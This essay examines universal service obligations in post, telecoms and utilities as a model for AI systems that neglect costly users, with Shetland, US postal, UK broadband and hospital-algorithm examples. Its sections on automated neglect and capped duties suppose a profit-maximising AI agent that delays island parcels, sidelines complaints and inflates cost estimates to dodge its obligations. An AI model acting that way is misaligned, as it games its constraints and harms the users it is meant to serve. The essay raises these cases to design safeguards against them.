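# Universal service obligations as a model for AI systems that neglect unprofitable users

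## What universal service means and why it is proposed for AI

A universal service obligation is a legal duty to supply everyone in a territory with a defined minimum of a service, at a regulated or affordable price, even if some of them are unprofitable to serve. Governments have imposed this duty on post offices, telephone companies and other utilities. Companies are now handing decisions about prices, routes and customers to software, which raises the question of whether AI systems should have a similar duty, so that people who are expensive to serve do not lose access.

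Parcel post to Shetland, the island group north of the Scottish mainland, shows what a universal service duty changes. In 2026 Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, reported that a woman in Lerwick, the islands' main town, had tried to order plant pots from a small business. Postage cost £4.99 to any address on the Scottish mainland and £24.99 to Shetland. Other islanders described surcharges of £10 to £50. Retailers and couriers are also free to refuse island orders altogether, and some do. Royal Mail, the national postal operator, may not do either with its basic letters and parcels. The *Postal Services Act 2011* requires a universal service that reaches every home, except in exceptional circumstances, at one public tariff for the whole country, and Royal Mail has to provide it. Its tracked and timed parcels fall outside the duty, and on those it adds an island surcharge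 much as its rivals do.

The US Postal Service delivers to Supai, a village of about 200 people in the Grand Canyon that has no road access. *Mule Mail* (Brandt, 2016) describes the mule train that carries letters, canned food and bottled water eight miles down the trail, six days a week. According to USPS's *In country* (2020), other delivery services avoid some remote areas because serving them would be unprofitable, and other shippers hand their rural parcels to the Postal Service for the last leg.

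### The economics in one example

The designated provider is the firm that the law places the obligation on. Royal Mail is the designated provider for British post, and Ofcom's *Universal service obligation* names BT and KCOM for telephone and broadband lines. A user is unprofitable if serving them adds more to the provider's costs than to its revenue at the price charged. Jain and Das, in *A Framework for Assessing Universal Service Obligations*, define the uneconomic part of the obligation as service to people whom an operator would leave out if it applied its normal test of profitability.

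Under that definition, whether a user is unprofitable depends partly on the price. The Lerwick customer may well be profitable at £24.99 but may not be at £4.99. A uniform price, meaning one price for all users whatever each costs to serve, therefore protects users who are expensive to serve but also makes some of them unprofitable.

Suppose a carrier delivers 1,000 parcels, 900 to mainland addresses at a cost of £4 each and 100 to islands at £14 each. The total cost is £5,000, so a uniform price of £5 breaks even. The carrier earns £1 on each mainland parcel and loses £9 on each island parcel, so the £900 mainland surplus covers the £900 island loss. This is called a cross-subsidy. Now suppose a rival offers mainland delivery only, at £4.50. Mainland customers switch to save 50p a parcel, the rival makes 50p on each, and the original carrier is left with 100 island parcels and a £900 loss.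 This is called cream-skimming, where firms enter the market to serve only the profitable users and so remove the surplus that pays for the rest. To break even again, the carrier would have to charge islanders the full £14, so the uniform price would no longer protect them.

Telephone companies worked on the same principle. Mueller (1997), in *Universal Service*, gives the example of a long-distance tariff that charges the same for a call between two remote Montana towns as for one between Philadelphia and New York, though heavy traffic makes the city call far cheaper to carry. On whether such transfers are fair, Consumer Scotland found in an earlier survey that 58% of consumers thought parcel delivery should cost the same regardless of location, but it also warns that changes to island surcharges could raise other people's bills.

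### From the penny post to a guaranteed minimum

The uniform price is older than the phrase "universal service". In 1837 Rowland Hill, an English schoolmaster and reformer, published the pamphlet *Post Office Reform*. Postage then rose with distance and the number of sheets, and the recipient usually paid. Hill calculated that carrying a letter between towns cost the Post Office a small fraction of a penny, and that most of the expense lay in handling letters and working out and collecting the charges. A single low price, paid in advance, would be close to the true cost of most letters and much cheaper to administer. Parliament adopted the plan, and the uniform penny post began in January 1840. Hill's argument for uniformity was mainly about cost and did not depend on some customers paying for others.

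The phrase entered American telephone policy in 1907, when Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, put the slogan "one system, one policy, universal service" into the company's annual report. AT&T's Bell system was then competing with thousands of independent telephone companies, and the rival networks did not connect, so subscribers to one could not call subscribers to another. Vail wanted a single system, run as a regulated monopoly, in which every subscriber could reach every other. Mueller shows that Vail was not promising a telephone in every home or low rates for the poor.

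Mueller (1994), in *Universal Service in Telephone History*, also credits the rivalry, rather than the monopoly that followed it, with bringing telephones to rural America. In 1895, after 18 years of Bell monopoly, rural areas had 62% of the population but only 3% of the telephones, about two for every 10,000 rural residents. Bell and the independents then raced each other into unserved territory, because neither network could reach the other's customers and each had to sign up its own. By 1920, both urban and rural areas of the United States had a level of telephone penetration that the rest of the developed world did not match until the 1970s.

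Sources disagree about when universal service came to mean helping people who are poor or costly to serve. USAC, which runs the American subsidy fund, traces the principle to the Communications Act of 1934 on its page *Universal Service*. Mueller disputes this and has the better evidence on when subsidy became policy. The words "universal service" never appear in the Act, and its sponsor in the House told Congress that it left existing law essentially unchanged. Regulators began deliberately using long-distance revenue to hold down household bills only around 1970, when roughly 85% of households already had a telephone. The Act's preamble gives USAC's account some support because it mentions a nationwide service at reasonable charges, but it states this as a broad aim and provides no mechanism for achieving it.

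The return of competition then forced governments to define universal service. Under monopoly there had often been a bargain, which Cawley's *Universal Service* describes as universal provision in exchange for a privileged market position, and nobody needed an exact list of what the monopolist owed. Once governments let rivals in, telephone companies and regulators warned that cream-skimming would destroy the surplus that funded universal provision, and legislators had to say what they wanted to keep. European Union law defined universal service as a minimum set of services, of specified quality, available to all users wherever they are, at an affordable price. The same law allowed compensation for the provider's net cost, which is the extra cost of operating with the obligation rather than without it, minus any benefits the obligation brings. *Universal Service*, by the Irish regulator ComReg,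 justifies guaranteeing a minimum where lack of access risks social exclusion, which keeps people from taking a full part in society and the economy.

A country can keep a minimum service requirement without designating a provider. Denmark did this for letters in January 2024, according to *Denmark’s postal reform* by the UPU, the United Nations agency for post. Danish carriers now need a licence, and those that operate nationwide must offer at least one letter or parcel product at a uniform price, which they set themselves. A company that already delivers newspapers and parcels carries most letters on the same rounds. The state still intervenes where it does not trust the market to deliver, through an agreement covering mail for blind people and a fund for sparsely populated small islands.

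### How an automated system can drop people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions such as setting prices, assigning vehicles or answering customers. If such an agent ran the parcel business above, with the price fixed at £5 and an instruction to maximise profit, it would refuse island parcels, because serving everyone earns nothing while serving only the mainland earns £900. It would do this even if no manager had mentioned islands. If the company blocked outright refusal, the agent could still raise profit by holding island parcels until a full load built up, sending islanders' complaints to the cheapest channel or, where it controls prices, quoting £24.99. A system that learns from past results may deepen the effect, because people who get slow or expensive service order less, and their few orders then look like weak demand. A human manager with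 the same target would have the same financial incentive but might notice the islanders and hesitate, whereas an optimiser takes account only of what its objective and constraints contain.

A floor constraint, the engineering counterpart of the legal duty, requires a system to keep every defined group of users at or above a stated minimum while pursuing its objective. In the example, the agent would look for the most profitable way to run the business that still delivers island parcels for £5 within, say, five days. It could redesign routes or share a ferry load with another carrier, but it could not raise profit by abandoning the islands.

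### The case for the transfer, in five premises

The argument for applying universal service to AI depends on all five premises below. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to act, and the other three are meant to show that this particular remedy would work.

1. **Some AI-mediated services matter enough that everyone should have a minimum of them.** "AI-mediated" covers two situations. An AI system may itself be the service, as when a chatbot helps someone fill in a benefits form, or it may stand between people and an older service such as delivery or credit. The best-known proposals concern AI as the service. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called in 2025 for a "Right to AI" with a baseline for everyone, and compared AI to electricity and clean water. The baseline would not include unmediated access to the most advanced systems. OpenAI sells the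 thing that it wants treated as a right, so it has an interest in the answer. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* proposes federal tokens that people could spend with any certified provider. That design attaches the support to the user and needs no designated provider. It also contrasts with an idea of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has suggested giving every citizen a monthly share of one company's model.

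2. **Profit-seeking systems leave costly users below that minimum.** The parcel arithmetic shows how this can happen. How often it does happen, and to whom, is a matter of fact. Commercial firms do sometimes reach costly users without any duty: the Lerwick customer in the end bought her plant pots on Amazon for much less, and a study before the Danish reform found carriers already delivering nationwide at uniform prices because it made business sense.

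3. **The minimum can be stated precisely enough to bind a machine.** Postal duties deal in things that anyone can count, such as addresses, days and prices. A minimum for an AI agent might have to cover the quality of an answer or the effort that goes into a complaint. The choice of groups matters as well. Royal Mail has a next-day target for each postcode area in Britain except three Scottish island groups, where, as Consumer Scotland points out, too few people live for their results to have much effect on the national figure. A floor written as an average would leave the same gap.

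4. **It can be paid for without defeating its purpose.** Somebody bears the loss on unprofitable users, whether other customers, rival firms through a levy, or taxpayers. The sums vary a great deal. Jain and Das cite an estimate by Oftel, then Britain's telecoms regulator, that universal service cost between nothing and 0.5% of network revenues. For the American post the burden is heavier: Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports that the value of the postal monopoly has fallen short of the cost of the obligation every year since at least 2019, by between $0.7 billion and $3.1 billion. An obligation defeats its purpose if paying for it prices out the people it was meant to protect, or if firms leave the market to escape it.

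5. **Compliance can be checked and enforced.** Regulators can punish failure in the post, and Ofcom fined Royal Mail £37.1 million over three years for missing its delivery targets. India's experience with village telephones in the 1990s was worse. Jain and Das report that more than half of the installed telephones did not work, though the villages counted as covered, and that private operators missed the rural quotas in their licences while the authorities could do little about it. An inspector can at least pick up a telephone and listen for a dialling tone. To check an AI agent, a regulator would need to know how each group of users fared, from records that the operator holds, about software that may change from one month to the next.

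## What the law requires in post, telecoms and utilities

Premise 3 is that someone can state a minimum precisely enough to bind a machine. Legislators have long tried to do this for human-run companies, with very uneven results. British postal law specifies the days of the week on which letters must arrive. American postal law requires "a maximum degree" of service to rural areas and lets the Postal Service decide how much that is.

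Every universal service obligation has to settle six things:

1. What service the provider owes, such as basic parcels but not tracked ones.
2. Who can claim it, which may be every address, every household or only people who ask.
3. The quality, such as speed, frequency or reliability.
4. The price, which may have to be uniform, affordable or merely non-discriminatory.
5. Which provider carries the duty.
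6. The exceptions, including any limit on what the provider must spend on one user.

A gap in one requirement can make the others ineffective. If the law fixed the price of sending a parcel to an island but not the delivery time, a carrier could charge that price and hold the parcel for a month.

### Post in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, Parliament sets the minimum service and Ofcom, the communications regulator, fills in the detail. The *Postal Services Act 2011* requires at least one delivery of letters every day from Monday to Saturday, and of parcels from Monday to Friday, to every home and business. It also requires collections on the same days, registered and insured post, and free post for blind people. The duty does not cover packets over 20 kilograms, and daily deliveries and collections can stop on public holidays, in emergencies, and wherever Ofcom considers the geography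 or other circumstances exceptional. Expense is not a listed exception, though a place that is very hard to reach may well count as exceptional.

Ofcom must consider whether the universal service as a whole is financially sustainable, including a reasonable commercial return for Royal Mail. If it is not, Ofcom can recommend a lower minimum, and ministers can amend the list of services with Parliament's approval. Ministers cannot use that power to set different rules for different places. Unless Ofcom declared Shetland exceptional, a minister who wanted to cut deliveries there would have to cut London's too, or get a new Act through Parliament.

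Ofcom's *The Postal Services (Universal Postal Service) Order 2012* gives the operator one working day after the day of collection to deliver First Class post (D + 1) and three to deliver Second Class post (D + 3). Saturday does not count as a working day for Second Class letters, so a letter collected on a Thursday is due by the following Tuesday.

In its *Review of the universal postal service and other postal regulation* (July 2025), Ofcom dropped the requirement to deliver Second Class letters six days a week, so Royal Mail may now deliver them on alternate weekdays. First Class letters still go out from Monday to Saturday, and the parcel rules did not change. Ofcom reasoned that people no longer need two six-day letter services and that the change would help keep the universal service affordable to run. Because First Class letters still satisfy the Act's six-day minimum, Ofcom could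 make the change by amending its own order, without new legislation. It also had to loosen the rules for bulk mail from banks, hospitals and government departments. Bulk mail is outside the universal service but makes up most of the letters on the same rounds, so Royal Mail would have saved very little if it still had to deliver bulk mail every day.

At the same time, Ofcom lowered the quality targets, which Royal Mail had been missing. Royal Mail must now deliver 90% of First Class mail by the next working day, down from 93%, and 95% of Second Class mail within three working days, down from 98.5%. The First Class target for individual postcode areas fell from 91.5% to 87%. In return, Ofcom added a requirement to limit long delays, under which 99% of First Class mail must arrive within three working days and 99% of Second Class mail within five.

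The limit on delays addresses a problem relevant to any system run to a target. The old headline target allowed 70 of every 1,000 First Class letters to be late, with no limit on how late. Once a letter was late, delivering it the next day rather than the next month did not help the operator meet that target. The new rules allow 100 letters to be late, but only 10 of them may take more than three working days. Those 10 still have no deadline, and the operator could meet the percentage even if all of them were addressed to the same few places.

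European law is looser, because it has to fit 27 countries. *Directive 97/67/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1997), the Postal Services Directive, gives users a right to an affordable postal service of specified quality throughout a country. Providers must collect mail and deliver it to homes at least five working days a week, except in exceptional circumstances or places. National governments settle most of the rest. The directive does not require a letter to cost the same in both directions across a border. *Postal services* (Bonini, 2026) reports a price of €3.07 from Belgium to Germany and €1.25 from Germany to Belgium.

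The directive is still in force. According to the European Parliament's *EU Delivery Act*, the European Commission intends to merge it with a regulation on cross-border parcels, and most respondents to the Commission's consultation agreed that an EU-wide minimum remains important. Bonini reports that Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's industry chief, expects to publish the proposal in the first quarter of 2027.

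### The American post and its undefined mission

The U.S. Code's *Title 39—Postal Service* governs the Postal Service, and most of its universal service language is broad. It gives the Postal Service general duties to serve "as nearly as practicable the entire population" at fair and reasonable rates, and to provide ready access to postal facilities, so far as reasonable economy allows. Its opening section, *Postal policy*, also requires a "maximum degree" of effective and regular service for rural areas and small towns where post offices do not cover their costs. Many such phrases date from the Postal Policy Act of 1958, which *Historical development of a USO in the United States* (2010) describes as the first official statement of national postal policy.

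A few requirements in US postal law are exact. The Postal Service must charge a uniform rate for sealed letters throughout the country. It may not close a small post office solely because it loses money, and it must give users 60 days' notice before closing any post office. It must deliver mail at least six days a week, except in holiday weeks, in emergencies, and in areas that already had fewer delivery days when Congress passed the Postal Service Reform Act in April 2022. Before that Act, the six-day rule depended on clauses Congress had attached to spending bills since the early 1980s.

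In June 2026 Robert Taub, vice chairman of the Postal Regulatory Commission, asked Congress to define the universal service obligation. He told a House subcommittee that Congress had fixed only six-day delivery (Taub 2026, *Taub Written Testimony*). This slightly overstates the problem, since the law also includes a uniform letter rate and a rule on closures. But he is right that larger gaps remain, because Title 39 does not list guaranteed products or set a delivery speed or a minimum level of access to post offices or collection boxes. All 46 of the Postal Service's products count as part of the universal service, including parcels it sells in competition with private carriers.

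The provider chooses its own delivery speed if the law doesn't set one. In 2021 the Postal Service proposed to slow some of its mail, and the Commission calculated that the delivery standard for 38.5% of First-Class Mail would lengthen by up to two days. The Commission also noticed that the Postal Service had singled out the mail that most often arrived late, which would make its targets easier to meet. The Commission's opinions on such changes are only advisory, and the Postal Service went ahead with this and later changes. Taub blames these changes for worse service across large parts of rural America. He says the present law lets the Postal Service "self-define" its obligation.

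The Commission has a stake in this argument, because it wants Congress to set broad criteria and let the Commission write the definition. But by Taub's account, the Postmaster General and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, want a definition too. In 2008 the Commission listed what a definition would have to contain: geographic scope, range of products, access, delivery frequency, price, quality and an enforcement mechanism. The list overlaps heavily with the six parts above but omits the choice of provider, which is hardly in doubt when the Postal Service has a legal monopoly on letters.

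### Repeal in Denmark

Denmark's 2024 reform abolished the role of designated provider for ordinary letters, which left PostNord, the national operator, free to stop carrying them. Its letter volume had fallen by more than 90% since 2000. PostNord (2025) lists only a temporary duty to handle international mail, besides the protections for blind people and small islands. PostNord announced in March 2025 that it would stop delivering letters, and it delivered its last one on 30 December 2025, according to the UPU.

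That left DAO, the newspaper and parcel company, as the only nationwide letter carrier. Copenhagen Economics' *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026) found that the service still met the old legal requirements but that prices had risen. This is evidence that a country can drop the duty without losing the service, but it is less clear how far the finding applies elsewhere. Danes receive most official mail electronically, so few people suffer much if letters cost more, and DAO already had its newspaper rounds. The licences kept the uniform price, so the provider was the only one of the six parts that Denmark really abolished. Customers now depend on DAO, which has been the only nationwide carrier for less than a year.

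### American telephones and the four factors

Congress took another route for telecommunications in 1996. Section 254 of the Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, does not list the services that everyone should have. It defines universal service as "an evolving level of telecommunications services" and tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set that level periodically. Under section 254(c)(1), the FCC must consider the extent to which a service:

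- (A) is essential to education, public health or public safety;
- (B) has been taken up by a substantial majority of residential customers through their own market choices;
- (C) is being deployed in public networks by telecommunications carriers;
- (D) is consistent with the public interest, convenience and necessity.

The FCC has to weigh these factors, but a service need not satisfy all of them. Its first list of services, in 1997, included touch-tone dialling, access to emergency services and a private line rather than one shared with neighbours, all of which most households already had.

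Factor B favors services that most homes already buy. This protects telephone customers from paying to spread a novelty that most people do not want. It also counts against a service that few people have because it is expensive or unavailable where they live, which is where support could make the most difference. Factor A can favor such a service, since a service can be essential to public health before most homes have it. The statute does not specify which factor takes priority.

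Section 254 also sets out principles for the FCC to follow. The most important for remote users is that people in rural and high-cost areas should have services and rates "reasonably comparable" to those in cities. This standard rises automatically when urban service improves, but somebody has to judge what is comparable. For long-distance calls, Congress left no room for judgment and barred companies from charging rural customers more than urban ones. That rule put into law the kind of uniform tariff that Mueller illustrated with two remote towns in Montana.

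In the United States, the universal service duty in telecoms falls on carriers designated as eligible for support, rather than on a single national company. Carriers that provide interstate service pay into a common fund, and only designated carriers can draw from it. In exchange, a designated carrier must offer the supported services throughout its designated area, though a company can avoid this obligation by declining the money.

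### The European code and the British cost threshold

The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 directive, requires member states to ensure that all consumers have affordable access, at a fixed location, to voice calls and adequate broadband. Each government decides what speed is adequate, taking into account what most of its consumers already have. The connection must at least support eleven uses listed in an annex, including email, online banking, searching for jobs, using government services, reading the news and making video calls of standard quality. A government may require particular companies to provide the service where the market and other public programmes have not made it available.

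This list is harder to measure against than a speed in megabits per second, but it shows what the speed is for. If government websites came to need twice the capacity, a country that kept the same speed requirement would no longer comply with the code, even if its network worked as well as before.

Britain's broadband obligation lets a home or business request a connection with a download speed of at least 10 megabits per second and an upload speed of at least 1. BT, or KCOM around Hull, has to provide it. The connection must also have a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds on speech, a data allowance of at least 100 gigabytes, and no more than 50 customers sharing the same capacity, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Confirms Starlink is Viable Alternative to 10Mbps UK Broadband USO* (2026). According to Ofcom's *Your right to request a decent broadband service* (2023), the customer pays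 what anyone else pays for the same package, up to £59.60 a month. Most connections should take no more than a year to build, though some may take two.

The law limits what the provider must spend. *Broadband universal service*, the schedule that defines the right, covers a connection that costs up to £3,400 to build, or more if the user pays the excess. A household whose connection costs £8,000 therefore pays £4,600. Some quotes have reached £1 million to £2 million, which makes the right useless in practice for those households.

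Neighbours can share the cost. Suppose ten eligible homes in a hamlet need a cable costing £60,000. Each home's share is £6,000, of which the scheme covers £3,400, leaving an excess of £2,600. BT automatically splits the bill this way if the excess is below £5,000 per home. A farmhouse with no eligible neighbours cannot share the cost.

ISPreview's *Biannual April 2026 Progress Update on BT's 10Mbps UK Broadband USO* (2026) reports that BT had built connections to more than 9,089 premises under the obligation by April 2026. About 39,000 premises still had no decent broadband over a fixed line or fixed wireless link in January 2026. Many of them may no longer qualify for a connection under the obligation, which applies only where no other service meets the standard at an acceptable price. In July 2026 Ofcom confirmed to ISPreview that Starlink, the satellite service, can count as an alternative.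 Starlink cost £40 a month, or £50 with the equipment rental, and BT had already begun to turn down applicants who could get it.

This is probably good news for most of these households. A 100-megabit satellite service today is better than a 10-megabit cable in two years, and far better than a £1 million bill. But Starlink has no duty to keep serving them or to hold its price. If it charged more than £59.60, or if trees blocked the dish's signal, the household could ask BT again, and the £3,400 threshold would still apply.

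### Gas, water and electricity

The duty to serve is much older than telephones. English common law required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers who offered their services to the public to accept anyone who would pay a reasonable price. American courts extended this duty to railways and then to gas, water, electricity and telephone companies. A utility with the right to serve an area must supply people there on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination, but it may refuse customers who will not pay or whose wiring is dangerous.

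Utilities have often argued that they should not have to provide unprofitable service. In *New York & Queens Gas Co. v. McCall* (1917), the US Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a gas company to extend its mains to an outlying part of Queens, despite the company's objection that the extension would be unprofitable. The Court said that a company that has taken on a public service may not serve only the profitable parts of its territory and leave other residents without a service that only it can provide.

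Regulators and courts require an electric utility to extend its lines to a new customer only if the extension is reasonable, given its cost, the revenue it is likely to bring in and the effect on other customers' bills. Utilities turn this test into a formula called a line-extension policy. The company builds a certain length of line at its own expense, or spends up to a fixed allowance, and the new customer pays for the rest. If the allowance is $3,000 and the line costs $20,000, the customer pays $17,000. Some policies refund part of that if neighbours later connect to the same line. British law is similar. Under the Electricity Act 1989, the local network company must connect premises on request, but it can charge its reasonable costs and can refuse where a connection would be unreasonable in all the circumstances.

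In countries that have opened electricity to competition, one company usually runs the local wires and other companies sell the power that flows through them, so a customer can lose their supplier even when their connection works. If a seller goes bankrupt, a supplier of last resort takes over its customers at once. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used this procedure more than two dozen times in 2021 and 2022, when soaring wholesale prices put many small suppliers out of business.

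The EU Electricity Directive of 2019 splits universal service between suppliers and network companies. Households, and small businesses if a member state chooses to include them, have a right to electricity of a specified quality at competitive, transparent and non-discriminatory prices, though the directive does not require a uniform price. Network companies must connect them. A 2024 amendment required countries without a supplier of last resort to set one up, at least for households. A duty on AI services would also have to divide responsibility between companies, because the company that deals with the public often rents its model from another, and either could cut a user off.

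### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Service | For whom | Quality | Price | Provider | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK post | Letters, and parcels up to 20 kg | Every home and business | First Class six days a week, Second Class on alternate weekdays, parcels on weekdays | Affordable and uniform | Royal Mail | Holidays, emergencies, exceptional conditions |
| EU post | Basic letters and parcels | All users, everywhere in the territory | Five days a week; other standards mostly national | Affordable | Each country decides | Exceptional circumstances or geography |
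| US post | No list in law | Everyone, "as nearly as practicable" | Six days a week; no speed in law | Fair and reasonable; uniform for sealed letters | US Postal Service | Holiday weeks, emergencies, areas with fewer days in 2022 |
| US telecoms | Set by the FCC using four factors | People in all regions | Reasonably comparable with cities | Affordable and reasonably comparable with cities | Carriers that accept designation | Carriers can decline designation and support |
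| EU telecoms | Voice and adequate broadband | All consumers | Enough for eleven listed uses | Affordable | Companies designated where the market falls short | No designation where the market delivers |
| UK broadband | Fixed-location connection | Homes and businesses, on request | 10 megabits down, 1 up | Up to £59.60 a month | BT, or KCOM around Hull | No duty if an affordable alternative exists; user pays build costs above £3,400 |
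| US utilities | Connection and supply | Applicants in the service area | Adequate and safe | Reasonable and non-discriminatory | The local utility | User pays beyond the line allowance; unreasonable extensions |
| EU electricity | Connection and supply | Households, and small businesses if the country chooses | Set nationally | Competitive and non-discriminatory | Network company and supplier | Connection charges set nationally |

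### Precise rules and vague standards

An engineer could turn much of the British postal order into a floor constraint almost word for word, requiring delivery of every Second Class letter within three working days, at one price, to every address. Someone would have to replace the American standard of a "maximum degree" of service with a number before an automated system could follow it. If the operator chose that number, it would be setting the minimum for its own service.

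Precise rules also go out of date and protect only what they specify. The minimum broadband speed under the British obligation has been 10 megabits per second since the government wrote the rule in 2018, while the monthly price limit has risen from £45 to £59.60. Shetland customers still pay delivery surcharges because retailers mostly use parcel services that the uniform tariff does not cover. A company with a capable optimiser would find such gaps quickly.

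Section 254 is also vague, but Congress assigned its interpretation to the FCC. Title 39 leaves most of the interpretation to the Postal Service, which bears the cost of its own decisions. Who interprets the standard therefore matters at least as much as how vague it is. The British arrangement for post looks like the best model for premise 3. Parliament set a short list of minimum requirements that is hard to weaken for one region alone, and a regulator sets numerical targets to implement them and revises those targets when people's needs change. The drawback is that the regulator has to keep doing this work. Ofcom needed research, a consultation and a formal decision to change the delivery days for one class of letter.

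### Absolute duties and capped duties

Royal Mail cannot refuse to deliver a basic letter because an address is too expensive to reach, but BT can charge a household for any connection costs above £3,400. A cap like this protects moderately unprofitable households but leaves the most expensive ones, for whom universal service exists, to pay the excess or go without.

There is still a good argument for caps. The £1 million that might connect one remote house would pay the full £3,400 allowance for 294 others, and other customers would have to pay it. Caps also suit services in which the provider has to build something for each user. A postal worker who already drives past a farm can deliver one more letter for very little, whereas a new cable may cost a hundred times more at one house than at another. Where an AI system is itself the service, adding a user seldom requires construction, so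 the case for a cap per person is weaker. Where the system sends out vans or engineers, its costs still depend on roads and distance.

A cost cap also gives the provider a reason to estimate high. BT estimates the cost of each connection, which determines how much BT and the household must each pay. An AI agent told to maximise profit and to serve everyone who costs less than a threshold could save money by basing its estimates on the most expensive plausible route. A capped service obligation for AI would therefore need a cost formula that the operator does not control.

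## How neglect differs from discrimination, deception and ordinary pricing

Premise 2 is that profit-seeking systems leave costly users below the minimum. To measure how often this happens, a researcher first has to know which cases count, because a late parcel or a refused loan can have several causes. Existing law already deals with some of these causes.

Neglect means refusing, delaying, degrading or overpricing service to users because serving them properly is unprofitable, whether or not the provider intends it. "Properly" has to refer to a stated minimum, or every difference in service would count as neglect. If the minimum is delivery within five days, a carrier that reaches London in one day and Shetland in three is not neglecting Shetland. The minimum can be set by law or by the level of service a provider advertises.

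Serving a user "does not pay" when it does not help the system meet the target its operator has set. For a parcel company, that target is usually profit. For a hospital or a government office, it may be savings, cases closed or average waiting time. If an agency judges its chatbot by the number of conversations it finishes in an hour, serving people with complicated problems "does not pay" because their conversations take longer, even though no money is involved.

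One way to test whether neglect is the cause of poor service is to change the payoff from serving a user and keep the user the same. Suppose a subsidy made each island parcel as profitable as a mainland one. If the carrier would then deliver island parcels on time, it had been neglecting islanders. If it would still deliver them late, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the weather or in a dislike of islanders. We can only guess what a human manager would have done, but an engineer can often change the payoff in software and run it again.

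### Discrimination, deception and cost

Discrimination depends on who the user is. American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice is unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A carrier that turned away profitable customers out of racial prejudice would be discriminating against them but not neglecting them. If it dropped a remote farming village because the drive cost too much, it would be neglecting the villagers, who might have no protected trait in common. Neglect and discrimination often occur together, because race, poverty and location overlap.

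Deception depends on what the provider told the user. A carrier that promises islanders two-day delivery and then holds their parcels for a month is deceiving them. If it holds the parcels because the ferry is expensive, it is also neglecting the islanders. If the carrier announced the one-month wait in advance, it would no longer be deceiving them, but their parcels would still take a month to arrive.

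Ordinary pricing is harder to separate from neglect. In the parcel example, an island delivery costs the carrier £14. If nothing limits the price, charging £14 is not neglect, because the carrier is willing to serve anyone who covers the cost. If it quotes £24.99 to deter islanders, it is in effect refusing to serve them. If it quotes £24.99 because islanders have no other carrier, they become its most profitable customers, and the problem is market power. If the law caps the price at £5, charging £14 is overpricing regardless of what the delivery costs.

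A price that only reflects cost can still exclude people, as the £1 million broadband quotes do. Legislators should decide whether other people pay part of that bill, and a company that charges its true costs has not neglected anyone by leaving that decision to legislators.

### How an optimiser comes to neglect people

The simplest reason is that some users cost more to serve, as the islanders do. The system's information about them is accurate, so better data or a better model will not help. It will serve these users only if someone changes its constraints or pays more for serving them.

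Companies may also neglect users because they lack data on them. Suppose a company's system answers customers' questions, and 2% of customers speak a dialect that rarely appeared in its training data. The system gets 30% of their questions wrong and 5% of everyone else's, for an overall error rate of 5.5%. Cutting the dialect speakers' error rate to 5% would lower the overall rate by only half a percentage point. The developers could get almost the same improvement by cutting everyone else's error rate from 5% to 4.5%, which may well be cheaper. Lenders have a similar problem with applicants who have little borrowing history, and a lender that refuses them never finds out whether they would have repaid. Some of these users might be profitable if anyone paid to collect the data.

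A system can also neglect people because its target is a poor proxy for what they need. In the best-known case, American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2019 audit by Obermeyer and colleagues covered 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 white. The algorithm used health spending as a proxy for illness. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it gave Black patients scores that were too low and passed over many who needed help. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

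Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one sees doctors often and costs $10,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $6,000. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone above $8,000, only the first patient gets it. That result is wrong even if the hospital predicts spending perfectly. Something close to this happened in practice. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both racial groups, so checking its accuracy by race would not have revealed the problem.

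*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that correcting the proxy would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so even before the correction they received more than their share by head count. An auditor who compared the 17.7% with the 12% might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them. The auditor would see the neglect only by comparing the help patients received with how ill they were, so a floor for a service like this has to take need into account.

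The Black patients fit the definition of neglect even though the hospital did not set out to avoid them and they were not unprofitable in the ordinary sense. They fit it because the algorithm's target was spending, and a sick patient who had cost little added little to it. The same would presumably apply to a white patient who lives three hours from a clinic and seldom goes, though the audit compared patients by race and did not measure the effect of distance.

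The audit has limits, which the researchers acknowledged. It covered one algorithm at one medical centre, and the software was much simpler than today's AI agents. But the fault lay in the choice of target, and a more capable system would optimise for the wrong target more effectively. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. When the proxy is at fault, changing it is a better remedy than adding a floor. A floor is still a useful backstop, because an operator may not notice for years that its proxy is wrong.

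### Amazon's delivery exclusion in Washington

In June 2022 Amazon stopped using its own branded trucks to deliver Prime orders to 20019 and 20020, two Washington, DC ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, and relied on UPS and the Postal Service instead. Prime costs $139 a year, and Amazon advertises it heavily for fast delivery. In 2021, more than 72% of Prime packages in the two ZIP codes arrived within two days. In 2023 only 25% did in 20019 and 24% in 20020, while the figure for the whole District had risen above 74%. About 48,000 members in the two areas were paying the full price. These figures come from the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* (December 2024).

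Amazon said it made the change solely to protect drivers, because people had targeted those delivering its packages there (Hadero, 2024, *Lawsuit*). It denied discriminating against or deceiving anyone, and said customers could always see at checkout when an order would arrive. It also said that since 2022, nearly 1.5 million products had reached Prime customers in the two ZIP codes within two days. That figure is a count rather than a rate, so it does not contradict the District's percentages, and members there had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years.

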